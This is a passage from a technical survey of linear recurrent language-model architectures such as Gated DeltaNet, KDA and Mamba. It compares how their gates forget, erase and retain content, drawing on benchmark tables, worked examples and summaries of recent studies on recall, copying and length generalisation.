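| Gated DeltaNet | 16.40 | 52.1% |
| KDA | 16.81 | 52.3% |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 16.30 | 51.4% |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 16.45 | 52.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 53.1% |

Gated DeltaNet-2 did best on both measures. Among the older models, more precise control didn't always give better results. KDA had worse perplexity than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-3 SISO had lower accuracy than Mamba-2, so differences of this size may depend on the training recipe. In hybrid models with 31.6 billion parameters and some full attention layers, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7%, compared with 61.3% for KDA and 60.1% for Mamba-2.

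Ablations suggest that precise erasing matters more than precise writing. Perplexity was 16.12 when only the erase gate varied by channel and 16.55 when only the write gate did. Both versions kept the two gates separate, so the comparison measures the benefit of channel-wise detail, not of separating the gates. Another version kept both kinds of gate but replaced the delta rule with plain addition. Its perplexity was 16.28, and it lost 7 to 18 points on three retrieval tests.

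Even in this model, erasing by key works only with the current token's key. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) points out that b_t changes the weight of each key channel, but the erase vector still comes from the current key. Suppose the model stores meetings by day and the text says that a meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday. The model needs to write the new entry under Tuesday and erase the outdated one under Monday. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) handles this case by using separate addresses for erasing and writing.

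### KDA+ and the danger of asymmetric erasure

Gated DeltaNet-2 reads the old content with b_t⊙k_t but subtracts it along k_t. If these directions differ, erasing can make the state *larger*. Suppose two kinds of token alternate, neither writes anything, and the decay factors are all 1:

```
token A:  k = (0.6, 0.8),  b = (1, 0)
token B:  k = (0.8, 0.6),  b = (0, 1)
```

Let one column of the state contain (1, −0.6).

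1. Token A reads 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from the first row and subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8). The column becomes (0.64, −1.08).
2. Token B reads 0.6 × (−1.08) = −0.648 from the second row and subtracts −0.648 × (0.8, 0.6). The column becomes (1.16, −0.69).

Two erasures have enlarged the column by about 16%. After 200 tokens, it is about two million times its original size. Decay factors below about 0.93 would stop the growth, but the layer would then forget almost everything within 100 tokens.

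Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, traced failures in long-context training to this effect. They proved that an erase step can enlarge some states whenever b_t⊙k_t and k_t aren't parallel. In KDA and Gated DeltaNet, both directions are k_t, so erasing never enlarges the state. KDA+ keeps the channel-wise gate but splits it evenly between reading and subtracting:

```
u_t = √b_t ⊙ k_t
r_t = √(1 − α_t²) ⊙ (k_t − u_t)
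S_t = (I − u_t u_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_{t-1} + (u_t + r_t)(w_t⊙v_t)^T      (KDA+)
```

For token A, u is (0.6, 0), so the erase step shrinks only the first row. But if KDA+ also wrote only along u_t, a channel with b = 0 could neither erase nor write. The vector r_t restores the missing write in proportion to how much the channel decays, from none of it at α = 1 to all of it at α = 0.

KDA+ thus restores part of the coupling that Gated DeltaNet-2 removed, since a channel that doesn't erase can write strongly only if it also forgets. Zhang and colleagues proved that if values have length at most V, the state's size after T tokens is at most V√(3T/2). Removing the factor √(1 − α_t²) lowered the average score on four retrieval tests from 25.4 to 13.5, while removing r_t entirely lowered it only to 22.2, so unrestricted writing did more harm than too little writing.

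The main comparison used 1.6-billion-parameter models, trained once each on texts of 64,000 tokens. RULER is a set of long-context tests.

| Recurrent model | WikiText perplexity at 64K | Average accuracy | RULER at 32K | RULER at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 7.68 | 49.0% | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 7.80 | 50.4% | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| KDA+ | 7.76 | 50.4% | 17.4 | 11.6 |

KDA+ clearly improved on Gated DeltaNet-2 at 128,000 tokens, twice the training length. Its advantage over KDA is less certain. KDA had the best perplexity, and its lower average accuracy came from one yes-or-no test, BoolQ, where it scored 44%. Without BoolQ, KDA averaged 49.6% and KDA+ 49.2%. In hybrid models, KDA+ led both older designs at 32,000 tokens, but all three were within 0.6 points at 128,000. The benefit of separate erase and write gates is therefore less certain in long-context training than the earlier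 results with 4,000-token texts suggested.

### Each update as a step of learning

The state can be seen as the weights of a small linear model that trains while it reads. Each token supplies one training example, with k_t as the input and v_t as the correct output. A natural loss is the squared error, and its gradient follows directly:

```
loss     = ½ |S^T k_t − v_t|²
gradient = k_t (S^T k_t − v_t)^T
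```

One step of gradient descent with learning rate β_t subtracts β_t times this gradient, which is the delta rule. The same kind of step gives plain addition when the loss is −(S^T k_t)·v_t, which is lower for outputs that point toward v_t.

Forgetting then corresponds to *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that shrinks all weights a little at each training step. If we add a penalty of (c/2)|S|² to the loss, the gradient step also multiplies the old state by 1 − β_t c. With a constant c, this is a coupled gate, because a higher learning rate β_t also means more decay. Gated DeltaNet computes the decay separately, and Yang and colleagues describe its α_t as adaptive weight decay.

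| Rule | Loss for the current pair | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | −(S^T k)·v | None |
| Mamba-2 | −(S^T k)·v | One factor per head |
| DeltaNet | Squared error | None |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error | One factor per head |
| KDA | Squared error | One factor per row |

This view explains several of the earlier results. The loss for plain addition has no minimum, since a larger state can always lower it, so repeated boilerplate keeps accumulating. With the squared error as the loss, updates stop once the state returns the right value. The learning rate β also has a limit, because a delta update multiplies the error by 1 − β, and the error grows if β is above 2. Longhorn, a related model, avoids this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for changing the state. Its effective learning rate for keys of length 1 is β/(1 + β), which is always below 1.

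The instability of Gated DeltaNet-2 is also consistent with this. If b_t⊙k_t and k_t aren't parallel, the update isn't a gradient step on any loss, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce one. Without r_t, the KDA+ update is again a gradient step on a squared error, with u_t as the input.

Collateral erasure corresponds to a problem in training neural networks, where learning a new example can undo what the network learned from earlier ones. Ordinary training reduces this by returning to old examples, but a recurrent layer processes each pair once and keeps no copy. Weight decay fades all old pairs unless later tokens renew them, so it makes sense only if older content is less likely to matter.

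The squared error also treats a line of filler as an example to learn, just like a name needed to answer a later question. It measures how accurately the state stores the current pair, not whether that pair will be useful later. The model can account for future use only through the gates, keys and values that it learns to compute from each token during ordinary training on next-token prediction.

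## Tests with and without distractors: when forgetting helps and when it hurts

Selective copying uses a separate symbol for filler, so a layer can recognise it from the current token alone. In ordinary text, the same word can matter in one place and be irrelevant in another. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) introduced SelectivBench, a benchmark with both kinds of filler.

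### Ambiguous symbols with filler between them

The sequences come from an artificial grammar, a set of hidden states with rules for which state can follow which. Each state produces a symbol, but up to 40 states share a symbol, and the model must identify the state behind every symbol it reads. For example, the symbol A might stand for state A1, which occurs only after B, or state A2, which occurs only after C. If the model reads B and then A, the right answer is A1.

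| Test | Filler in training | Filler in testing |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | One empty step between symbols | The same |
| Noise | 0 to 10 noise vectors after each symbol | 10 after each symbol |
| Intruders | A forbidden symbol after 10% of symbols | A forbidden symbol after every symbol |
| Longer gaps | As in the noise test | Up to 100 noise vectors after each symbol |

Noise is easy to identify because a noise vector has a small random number in every position, while a real symbol is a single 1 among zeros. An intruder is a real symbol that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. Recognising one requires information about the current hidden state, which reaches a gate mainly through earlier layers.

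Bouhadjar and colleagues trained models with 8 layers and 10 to 100 million parameters on sequences of up to 200 symbols. They repeated each experiment on four datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest models, with the standard deviation over the four runs. Gated DeltaProduct is a version of Gated DeltaNet that makes four delta-rule updates per token.

| Model | State entries per layer | No filler | Noise | Intruders |
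|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grows with the text | 86 ± 0.5 | 77 ± 1 | 67 ± 7 |
| Mamba-2 | 332,000 | 92 ± 0.7 | 67 ± 1 | 64 ± 1 |
| Mamba | 166,000 | 89 ± 0.9 | 71 ± 1 | 63 ± 8 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 210,000 | 87 ± 0.8 | 74 ± 2 | 61 ± 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 210,000 | 87 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 | 57 ± 0.8 |
| GLA | 52,000 | 75 ± 1 | 68 ± 5 | 50 ± 1 |
| DeltaNet | 105,000 | 50 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 35 ± 0.1 |

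The ranking of the models depends on the filler. Gated DeltaNet beats Mamba-2 by nine points with noise but trails it by seven with intruders. Both differences are much larger than the spread between runs, although the noise test compared a Mamba-2 model with only 67 million parameters to a Gated DeltaNet model with 87 million. With intruders, the top three models are within four points of each other, and the Transformer and Mamba scores vary by seven or eight points between runs, so their order is uncertain.

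### Three explanations for the scores

Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute the ranking to three features. DeltaNet cannot clear its state quickly, GLA lacks coupled gates for forgetting and writing, and the models with a delta rule mix channels, so one part of the state can affect how another part changes. The experiments compare whole architectures, which differ in several of these features at once and in state size.

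Fast forgetting has the best support. Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to DeltaNet, scores 37 points higher than DeltaNet on sequences without filler, although its state is also twice as large. Forgetting may help even without filler because the grammar's next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol. Once a model has identified a state, everything before it is out of date. In principle, a model needs to remember only one hidden state, which takes a few bits. The Transformer is therefore unlikely to do well because its memory grows with the sequence, which is the explanation Bouhadjar and colleagues propose.

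The evidence for coupled gates is weaker. GLA does much worse than Mamba-2 with intruders, but its state is less than a sixth the size of Mamba-2's. Adding noise as filler lowers GLA's score by only 7 points, compared with 25 for Mamba-2. The results for channel mixing are also inconsistent. Both gated delta-rule models do well with noise but worse than Mamba-2 with intruders. Bouhadjar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network layers between the recurrent ones may already do the mixing.

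The models also rank in mostly the same order with intruders as without filler. Every recurrent model keeps 66% to 71% of its filler-free accuracy, and the Transformer keeps 78%. DeltaNet is therefore no more sensitive to intruders than Mamba-2, but is much worse at learning the grammar. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from testing with ten times as many intruders as in training, which would affect all models.

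In the test with longer gaps, Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct kept the highest accuracy, and Mamba-2 dropped more steeply than Mamba. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute the two leaders' accuracy to channel mixing, but DeltaNet also mixes channels and held up only about as well as Mamba, which doesn't. The Transformer fell nearly to chance even though its cache still held every symbol. Increasing the gaps from 10 to 100 raises the maximum sequence length from 2,200 tokens to 20,200, so the Transformer had to process positions and distances that never occurred in training. Attention failed in the same way on Gu and Dao's induction heads test.

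### Four facts among distractors

Models can also fail to learn selection at all. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained small two-layer models to recall one of four key-value pairs after a stretch of distractors. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 (a relative of KDA) scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in every run, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing, while attention scored 100%.

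Boesch and Wee attribute this to the training signal. With a single answer at the end of each sequence, the model gets almost no information about which tokens it should have kept out of its state. Lack of space cannot explain the low accuracy, because one-layer versions of the same models recalled eight pairs perfectly when there were no distractors. Decay is also unlikely to be the cause, since accuracy was as low at 64 tokens as at 256.

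Varying the distance between the pairs and the query at random during training, from zero up to the full length, was the only change, and a model that had been at chance could then reach 100% at the full distance. Results were close to all or nothing, with 7 of 10 runs exceeding 80% accuracy. Asking several questions per sequence without varying the distance worked in only 1 of 10 runs. These models read the text in both directions. A forward-only model trained with both changes succeeded in 5 of 10 runs.

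At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance grew on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it grew only while the model's accuracy stayed high. An architecture's poor score on distractors may therefore reflect its training more than its gates.

### MQAR without forgetting

A model has little to forget in MQAR, because each key keeps the same value throughout. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's version, the key-value pairs take up the first third of the sequence, and the rest is queries and filler. The filler is always the same token, which a model can keep out of its answers without a gate.

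Plain linear attention and DeltaNet, which have no forget gate, did best, especially on longer lists. GLA, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, which have forget gates, gradually caught up, so the gates mainly slowed learning.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) offer a possible reason in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*. In more than 3,000 runs on recall and copying, they found that Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates. On MQAR, DeltaNet was about as robust as the Transformer. They suspect that decay weakens the training signal. The signal about an early token passes through the same decays as the token's content, so a gate that erases the content also erases most of the information that could correct the gate.

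Their copying results also show that comparisons can easily mislead. A 150-million-parameter Mamba model scored 16% with 24 layers of width 1,024, but 100% with 12 layers of width 1,408. If both had the same number of state entries per channel, the 12-layer model's total state was about 30% smaller.

Boesch and Wee measured the effect of decay at a fixed state size of 1,024 entries. With 32 pairs, DeltaNet averaged 56% over 20 runs and Gated DeltaNet 52%, a difference well within chance. The gap was 32 points in the first three runs, so rankings based on a few runs may be unreliable. A short convolution had a much larger effect, raising Gated DeltaNet from 52% to 98%. Some of that gain depends on tuning, since Gated DeltaNet reached 87% without the convolution at a higher learning rate.

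### Copying 4,096 random tokens

When a model has to copy a random string, forgetting can only hurt. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single-layer models with 131,072 state entries to reproduce 4,096 random tokens. While the model wrote its copy, they froze the state and supplied the correct previous tokens, so the score depends on what the state kept as the model read the string.

In the table, a "fast" row is one that loses half its content in less than one token. The last column shows the results after the researchers switched off the decay in the trained model.

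| Model | Forget gate | Accuracy | Fast rows | Accuracy without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| DeltaNet | None | 90.4% | – | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | 88.0% | 0% | 88.0% |
| GLA, simplified | One per head | 83.7% | 0% | 83.7% |
| GLA | One per row | 66.8% | 30.7% | 58.4% |
| KDA | One per row | 48.5% | 43.7% | 0.4% |

With all its gates at 1, KDA is the same as DeltaNet, so it could have scored about 90%. Instead, many of its gates never learned to retain anything. The typical fast row in KDA kept about a hundred-millionth of its content per token, while nearly all other rows kept at least 95.8% over the whole string.

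The lost rows explain almost the entire deficit. KDA had about 72 working rows out of 128 in each head (56%) and retrieved 54% as many tokens as DeltaNet. GLA had 89 working rows (70%) and retrieved 73% as many tokens as linear attention.

Switching off the decay after training doesn't recover the lost space. A fast row contains little besides the current token, and the rest of the layer has learned to rely on that. Without decay, the row accumulates the sum of all tokens.

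Finer gates therefore worsened results on this task, although they improved language modelling. The failure may be specific to large models or long strings, since models up to width 256 all came within about 6% of linear attention's recall. The gate measurements also come from one run per model.

The delta rule has a smaller drawback. Each write slightly disturbs earlier items with overlapping keys, so DeltaNet copied the last eighth of the string with 92.9% accuracy and the first eighth with 87.6%.

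### How a fixed layer solves MQAR

A small example shows how the time-invariant layer in the proof by Huang and colleagues solves MQAR. Take two keys, a and b, and three values, so that each key's section of the state has three numbers:

```
a       = (10, 10, 10 |  0,  0,  0)
b       = ( 0,  0,  0 | 10, 10, 10)
value 1 = ( 1,  0,  0 |  1,  0,  0)
value 3 = ( 0,  0,  1 |  0,  0,  1)

convolution output = max(0, 10 × previous + current − 100)
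```

1. When value 3 follows a, the first section becomes 100 + (0, 0, 1) − 100 = (0, 0, 1). The second section is negative and becomes zero.
2. When b follows value 3, or one value follows another, all the sums are negative and the output is zero. Stretches of filler values therefore add nothing to the state.
3. When value 1 follows b, the output is (1, 0, 0) in the second section.
4. The recurrent layer adds these outputs with a decay of 1, so the state is (0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0) however much filler comes in between.
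5. When a returns as a query, the gate multiplies the state by a's vector. Only the first section remains, and it contains value 3.

Filler that directly follows a query enters the queried key's section. This is harmless when each key comes up only once, because the model has already given the answer.

The proof shows why success on MQAR is weak evidence about forgetting. Even the constructions by Huang and colleagues for Mamba and Mamba-2 set the decay to 1, so they forget nothing. In their selective layers, the input determines where to write and read, which reduces the required model width. For Mamba-2, this width grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, rather than in proportion to that number as it does with the fixed layer.

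### Replacing outdated answers

Erasure becomes necessary in the harder version of induction heads, where any symbol can return with a new successor:

```
input:   2  1  3  2  4  3  2  4
output:  –  –  –  1  –  2  4  3
```

The first 2 is followed by 1, and the second by 4. When 2 appears for the third time, the answer is 4, and the stored 1 is out of date. A layer that only adds would add the two values with equal weight and return the sum. Keeping the 1 out of memory would not have helped, because it was the correct answer when 2 appeared for the second time.

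Huang and colleagues solve the task with one state row per symbol, where each row stores that symbol's latest successor. To update it, the model must clear one row and leave the others alone. Mamba's step size Δ cannot do this directly, because it acts on a whole channel. The researchers therefore defined a variant, Mamba-Δ⊤, in which each row n has its own Δ and all channels c share it:

```
h_t[c,n] = exp(Δ_t[n] · A[c,n]) · h_{t-1}[c,n] + B_t[n] · x_t[c]
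```

When 4 follows 2, the convolution supplies both symbols. A very large Δ clears row 2, B writes the 4 there, and a Δ near zero preserves the other rows. The gate works like GLA's row gates, and the delta rule at full strength would make the same replacement. In experiments with vocabularies of 5 to 80 symbols, Mamba-Δ⊤ did at least as well as Mamba at every size.

Sometimes a memory should keep the old value. In another test by Boesch and Wee, distractors reuse the original keys with new values, and the correct answer is the *first* value. An update that replaces the old value solves induction heads but fails here. With an improved training schedule, 9 of 10 runs solved the task, but one-layer models always failed. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer may record which keys already have a value, so that the second can leave those values unchanged.

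### How much a forget gate can gain

The interference calculation gives a rough estimate of how much forgetting can help. With random keys, the squared error of a read grows in proportion to the number of stored items. If only a fraction r of those items can still matter, perfect forgetting reduces the squared error to about r times its original value.

In random copying, r is 1, so forgetting cannot help. In induction heads with 16 symbols and 1,000 tokens, only 16 of the 999 stored successors are current, so r is 1.6%. Old and new values also share keys, which makes the errors worse than estimated. In SelectivBench, only the latest hidden state matters, so r approaches zero as the sequence grows.

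The value of a forget gate thus depends on how much of the input is filler or out of date. A model can avoid storing filler, as the fixed layer does in MQAR, and then has nothing to erase. But outdated content was useful when the model stored it, so the model can only remove it later.

A gate also hurts when there is nothing to remove, because it must learn to stay near 1. In MQAR, this slowed training, and in the large copying test, KDA lost almost half of its usable state. A simpler model without a forget gate is therefore safer when r is close to 1 and the state has room for everything.

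## What trained language models keep and what they lose

Training text has no labels for irrelevant tokens, so a language model learns to keep whatever reduced its next-token errors at the text lengths it trained on. It may lose content that rarely helped prediction, and a gate that never had to close during training may stay open.

### How a gate can learn to filter

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that gradient descent can train a Mamba gate to favour relevant tokens. Their model sorts sequences into two classes, using one Mamba layer with a single gate followed by a small two-layer network. Each token is a slightly noisy copy of one of d perpendicular patterns, and only two of the patterns are relevant to the class. The gate is g = sigmoid(w·x), where x is the token and w is a learned vector, and the layer keeps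 a fraction 1 − g of its old state at each token. Before training, w is zero, so g is 1/2 for every token.

The proof covers two kinds of data. In the first, the class depends on which of the two relevant patterns occurs more often. Training on this data raises the gate for both patterns but hardly changes it for filler, which still enters at about half strength. Halving the difference between the two patterns' shares of the sequence quadruples both the training steps and the examples that the proof requires.

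In the second kind of data, each relevant pattern occurs twice, so counting no longer helps, and the class depends on which pair is close together. Training now pushes the gate down on filler and leaves it nearly unchanged on the relevant patterns, so the layer comes much closer to ignoring filler. But the required training grows quickly with the distance within the close pair. As long as g is 1/2, a token's trace shrinks to (1/2)^k after k steps, and so does the signal that could correct the gate. If the close pair is 10 tokens apart instead of 2, and the other pair is very far apart, the bound on training steps grows by a factor of 256 and the bound on examples by a factor of about 65,000. A real Mamba layer starts with much smaller step sizes, so its early training signal reaches further back.

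The theorem also assumes that B and C keep their random starting values, that the noise is small and that the network is very wide. As in selective copying, the gate can detect filler from the current token alone, which is often impossible in ordinary text.

You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, found that a trained model may select by position instead of content. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on MQAR with the key-value pairs at the start, at the end or scattered through the sequence, and tested each version on all three layouts:

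| Pairs in training | Tested at the start | Tested at the end | Tested scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| At the end | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The first model could store the pairs, but mostly when they appeared in the same part of the input as in training. When the same key occurred four times with different values, this model mainly returned values from the first quarter of the list, and the model trained with pairs at the end mainly returned values from the last quarter. According to You and colleagues, this happens because the short convolution that feeds Δ covers only a few tokens. They added a long convolution so that Δ could depend on distant tokens. The change required 4 million extra parameters and raised accuracy on a task with densely packed information from 0 to 80.5%.

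### A state that never had to forget

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of a gate that stays open in a language model. The researchers tested Mamba-2 on *passkey retrieval*, in which the model must recall a five-digit number hidden among repetitions of a few filler sentences. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, which the researchers give as the training length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number had appeared shortly before the question. If the models had merely forgotten old content, they should still have recalled recent numbers. The researchers concluded that old content was interfering with the recall of new content.

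The gate values support this. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's content after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, they would keep about 96% after 100,000 tokens, so these heads behave almost like plain linear attention.

Chen and colleagues then made the model forget without retraining it. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The first change alone halves old content about every 6,900 tokens. Another method kept only the last r tokens, which is possible because the update is linear:

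```
window state = S_t − (α_{t−r+1} · … · α_t) S_{t−r}
```

The second term is what remains of everything before the window, so subtracting it leaves the newer content unchanged. Both methods reduced the loss on long texts, but the weaker writes made predictions worse on short texts.

According to Chen and colleagues, the state was too large for the training length. If a state has room for everything in a training text, forgetting brings no benefit, and the model never learns to forget. They trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on texts of 512 tokens and tested it during training. Early on, it could retrieve passkeys from longer texts. As training continued, it improved within 512 tokens but gradually lost this ability.

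They also looked for the shortest training length at which a model stays stable on long inputs. A model passed if its loss over a million tokens never exceeded twice the highest loss within its training length. The results fit a straight line:

```
training length needed ≈ 5.17 × state size − 4.47
```

with length in thousands of tokens and state size in millions of entries. The 130-million-parameter model, with 4.8 million entries, needs about 20,000 tokens, and the 370-million-parameter model, with 12.9 million, needs about 62,000. The line rests on only a few models and gives a negative length for the smallest one, with 0.8 million entries.

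It also doesn't fit well with the idea that models learn to forget only once the state is full. In the recall tests, models retrieved one item per 32 state entries. At that ratio, 12.9 million entries could hold about 400,000 items, more than six times the number of tokens at the threshold. Either language modelling uses the state much less efficiently than those tests do, or something other than a full state makes the models stable.

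Further training on long texts also extended recall, and the 370-million-parameter model then retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from contexts of 256,000 tokens. The longest reliable context grew exponentially with state size, starting at about 16,000 tokens for a state with 4.8 million entries. Passkey retrieval, like the induction heads test, measures how long a model can retain one item, not how many items it can hold.

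### Too much content or unfamiliar states

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer another explanation for the same breakdown, which they call the *unexplored states hypothesis*. In training, every text starts from an empty state, so training covers only the states that arise within the first few thousand tokens. On longer texts, the state takes on values that the rest of the network was not trained to handle.

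To measure how strongly old tokens affect a prediction, they compared the model's probabilities after the full text with its probabilities after only the most recent part:

```
effective remembrance = ½ Σ_x | p(x | full text) − p(x | recent part) |
```

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Zero means the older part makes no difference, and 1 means the two predictions don't overlap at all. In models that failed on long texts, removing just the earliest tokens changed the predictions considerably, although text that distant should rarely matter.

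Their main remedy, *state passing*, starts each training text with the final state from an unrelated text. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1% of the original training, Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens remained stable up to 128,000 tokens. The earliest tokens also had less effect. Starting from suitably scaled random noise also exposed models to more states.

State passing doesn't directly require forgetting. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, it made the state larger at almost every position, but the size changed little after the training length. In the original model, the state's spread nearly doubled between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. A large state is therefore not harmful in itself, which counts against the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' explanation. Their sliding window fits both explanations, since subtracting old content reduces interference and also returns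 the state to the range seen in training.

The two studies agree that long training on short texts causes the problem. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained an 85-million-parameter model on texts of 1,024 tokens, and it failed on longer texts only after training on more than 7.5 times the data usually considered efficient for its size. But they say the official Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, not 8,000. If they are right, those models could retrieve passkeys at four times their training length before failing.

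Another difference is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues also carried states over between training texts, in chains of 12, and still found that larger states needed longer texts. Their test was stricter because it ran to a million tokens, so state passing may only delay the breakdown. Comparing the gates before and after state passing would show whether the models learn to forget or to read a fuller state.

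### Lost numbers and names

A model can also lose content long before its state is full. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied which tokens disappear from texts of only 4 to 256 tokens. Their method has three steps:

1. A pretrained Mamba reads a text. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A second Mamba, the decoder, starts from the first model's final state and learns to write out the text.
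3. The researchers compare the copy with the original. A token's *omission rate* is the share of its occurrences that are missing from the copy.

With a 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between copy and original was 98.6% for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0% for 128 and 66.6% for 256. In 256-token newspaper texts, the model omitted numbers more often than any other part of speech (50.8%) and organisations more often than any other type of name (35.8%). With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%, but they were still the highest in their groups.

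Wrong numbers were often far off. In the smaller model, the average error was 8.4 times the size of the correct number. For whole texts of 256 tokens, the small model's overlap scores were:

| Kind of text | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| General web text | 69.7% |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3% |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6% |
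| Random numbers | 0.5% |

Lack of space is an unlikely cause. At this model size, Mamba has about 600,000 state entries, roughly an eighth of Mamba-2's 4.8 million. At 32 entries per token, Mamba's state would still have room for more than 18,000 tokens.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the models omit some kinds of words more often because those words are rarer in the training data. In a sample of the Pile, Mamba's training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, each noun 30 times, and each determiner, such as "the", about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. Texts that were harder for the model to predict also lost more tokens. But rarity can't explain the whole ranking. In the larger model, punctuation was among the categories omitted most often after numbers, although each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times on average, more than the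 average verb or adjective.

The decoder is itself a language model, so it can often restore a missing "the" from grammar, but it can't infer whether a missing number was 42 or 57. A high omission rate for numbers may therefore partly reflect how hard they are to infer. The decoder may also fail to extract information that the state contains. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and argue that their method reproduces earlier findings, such as the decline with length. Their evidence on position is less clear, because the text reports more omissions at the beginning of a sequence, while the caption of the corresponding plot reports more errors toward the end.

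### Recency bias

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, argue that forgetting old content is built into the architecture. They measure the influence of an input x_s on a later output y_t by how much y_t changes when x_s changes slightly. If every decay factor is below 1 and the largest is a_max, then

```
influence of x_s on y_t ≤ constant × a_max^(t−s)
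```

so influence falls at least exponentially with distance, whatever the gates depend on. How much this matters depends on a_max. For the slow heads that Chen and colleagues found, it is about 0.9999996, and the bound has barely fallen after 8,000 tokens. The theorem therefore allows memories long enough for any practical text.

Wang and colleagues found that in Mamba models of several sizes, the influence of earlier tokens fell exponentially with distance both before and after training, so the starting values of the gates account for some of the bias toward recent tokens. In a test that hides a false statement in a long document, the 7-billion-parameter Mamba-Codestral retrieved the statement less often when it was near the beginning. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well at all positions.

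Another experiment had models classify small images, reading 1,024 pixels in order and giving an answer at the end. The researchers then replaced 32 pixels with noise:

| Model | Original image | Noise in the last 32 pixels | Noise in the first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

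With ten classes, noise in 3% of the pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance. Mamba may still use the rest of the image under normal conditions. Noise unlike anything in training could produce very large step sizes, which would overwrite a state that had held information from the whole image.

Wang and colleagues propose *polarization*, which fixes the decay of one state channel at 1 and another at 0, and trains the rest. The first channel keeps old content from fading. The second holds only the current token, which counters *over-smoothing*, the tendency of tokens to become more alike as each layer mixes them with their predecessors. Polarization improved associative recall and let deeper models improve further.

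Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, attribute the benefit to learned decay values collapsing into a narrow range. This collapse doesn't happen in all trained models. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying test, the row gates of GLA and KDA split into a very fast and a very slow group. Polarization also creates a channel that never forgets, which is what Chen and colleagues blame for the breakdown on long texts. A model can keep filler out of this channel by writing weakly, but whatever does get in can't fade. Polarization may thus improve recall of distant facts within the training length while making the model less stable beyond it.

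### Rare word pairs and the incentive to remember

Forgetting may also persist because remembering barely improves a model's overall score. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared language models and found that the four recurrent designs nearly matched softmax attention on ordinary tokens, but all did worse on the 1.7% of tokens that complete a rare pair from earlier in the text. The table shows their extra loss in *nats*, the unit used when loss is computed with natural logarithms.

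| Token to predict | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a rare pair, last seen under 512 tokens ago | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Completes a rare pair, last seen 512 or more tokens ago | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Rare token, returns after a different token, 512 or more tokens later | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Rare token, returns after the same token, 512 or more tokens later | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

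The gap between softmax attention and the recurrent models is largest when the preceding token is an exact cue to something much earlier in the text. Softmax attention can match that cue to a single earlier entry, while a recurrent model must have kept both the cue and the item associated with it intact in its state.

The gap per token is largest on these tokens, but there are so few of them that they account for just 7% of DeltaNet's total disadvantage. If KDA matched softmax attention on every rare pair, its average loss would fall by only about 0.002 nats. Training therefore gives little incentive to improve recall, even where a user would immediately notice its absence. The incentive also depends on how common such tokens are in the data. They made up 3.8% of an openly available part of the Pile.

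Question-answering tests can also hide the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents with random words and checked whether models returned the replacements. When asked the original question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, softmax attention returned the replacement in 16.4% of cases and KDA in 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words before the answer, softmax attention returned it in 73.8% of cases and KDA in 60.3%. Both models could therefore retrieve much more than the original questions showed, and the gap between them grew from 2 to 13.5 percentage points.

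### What copy training recovers

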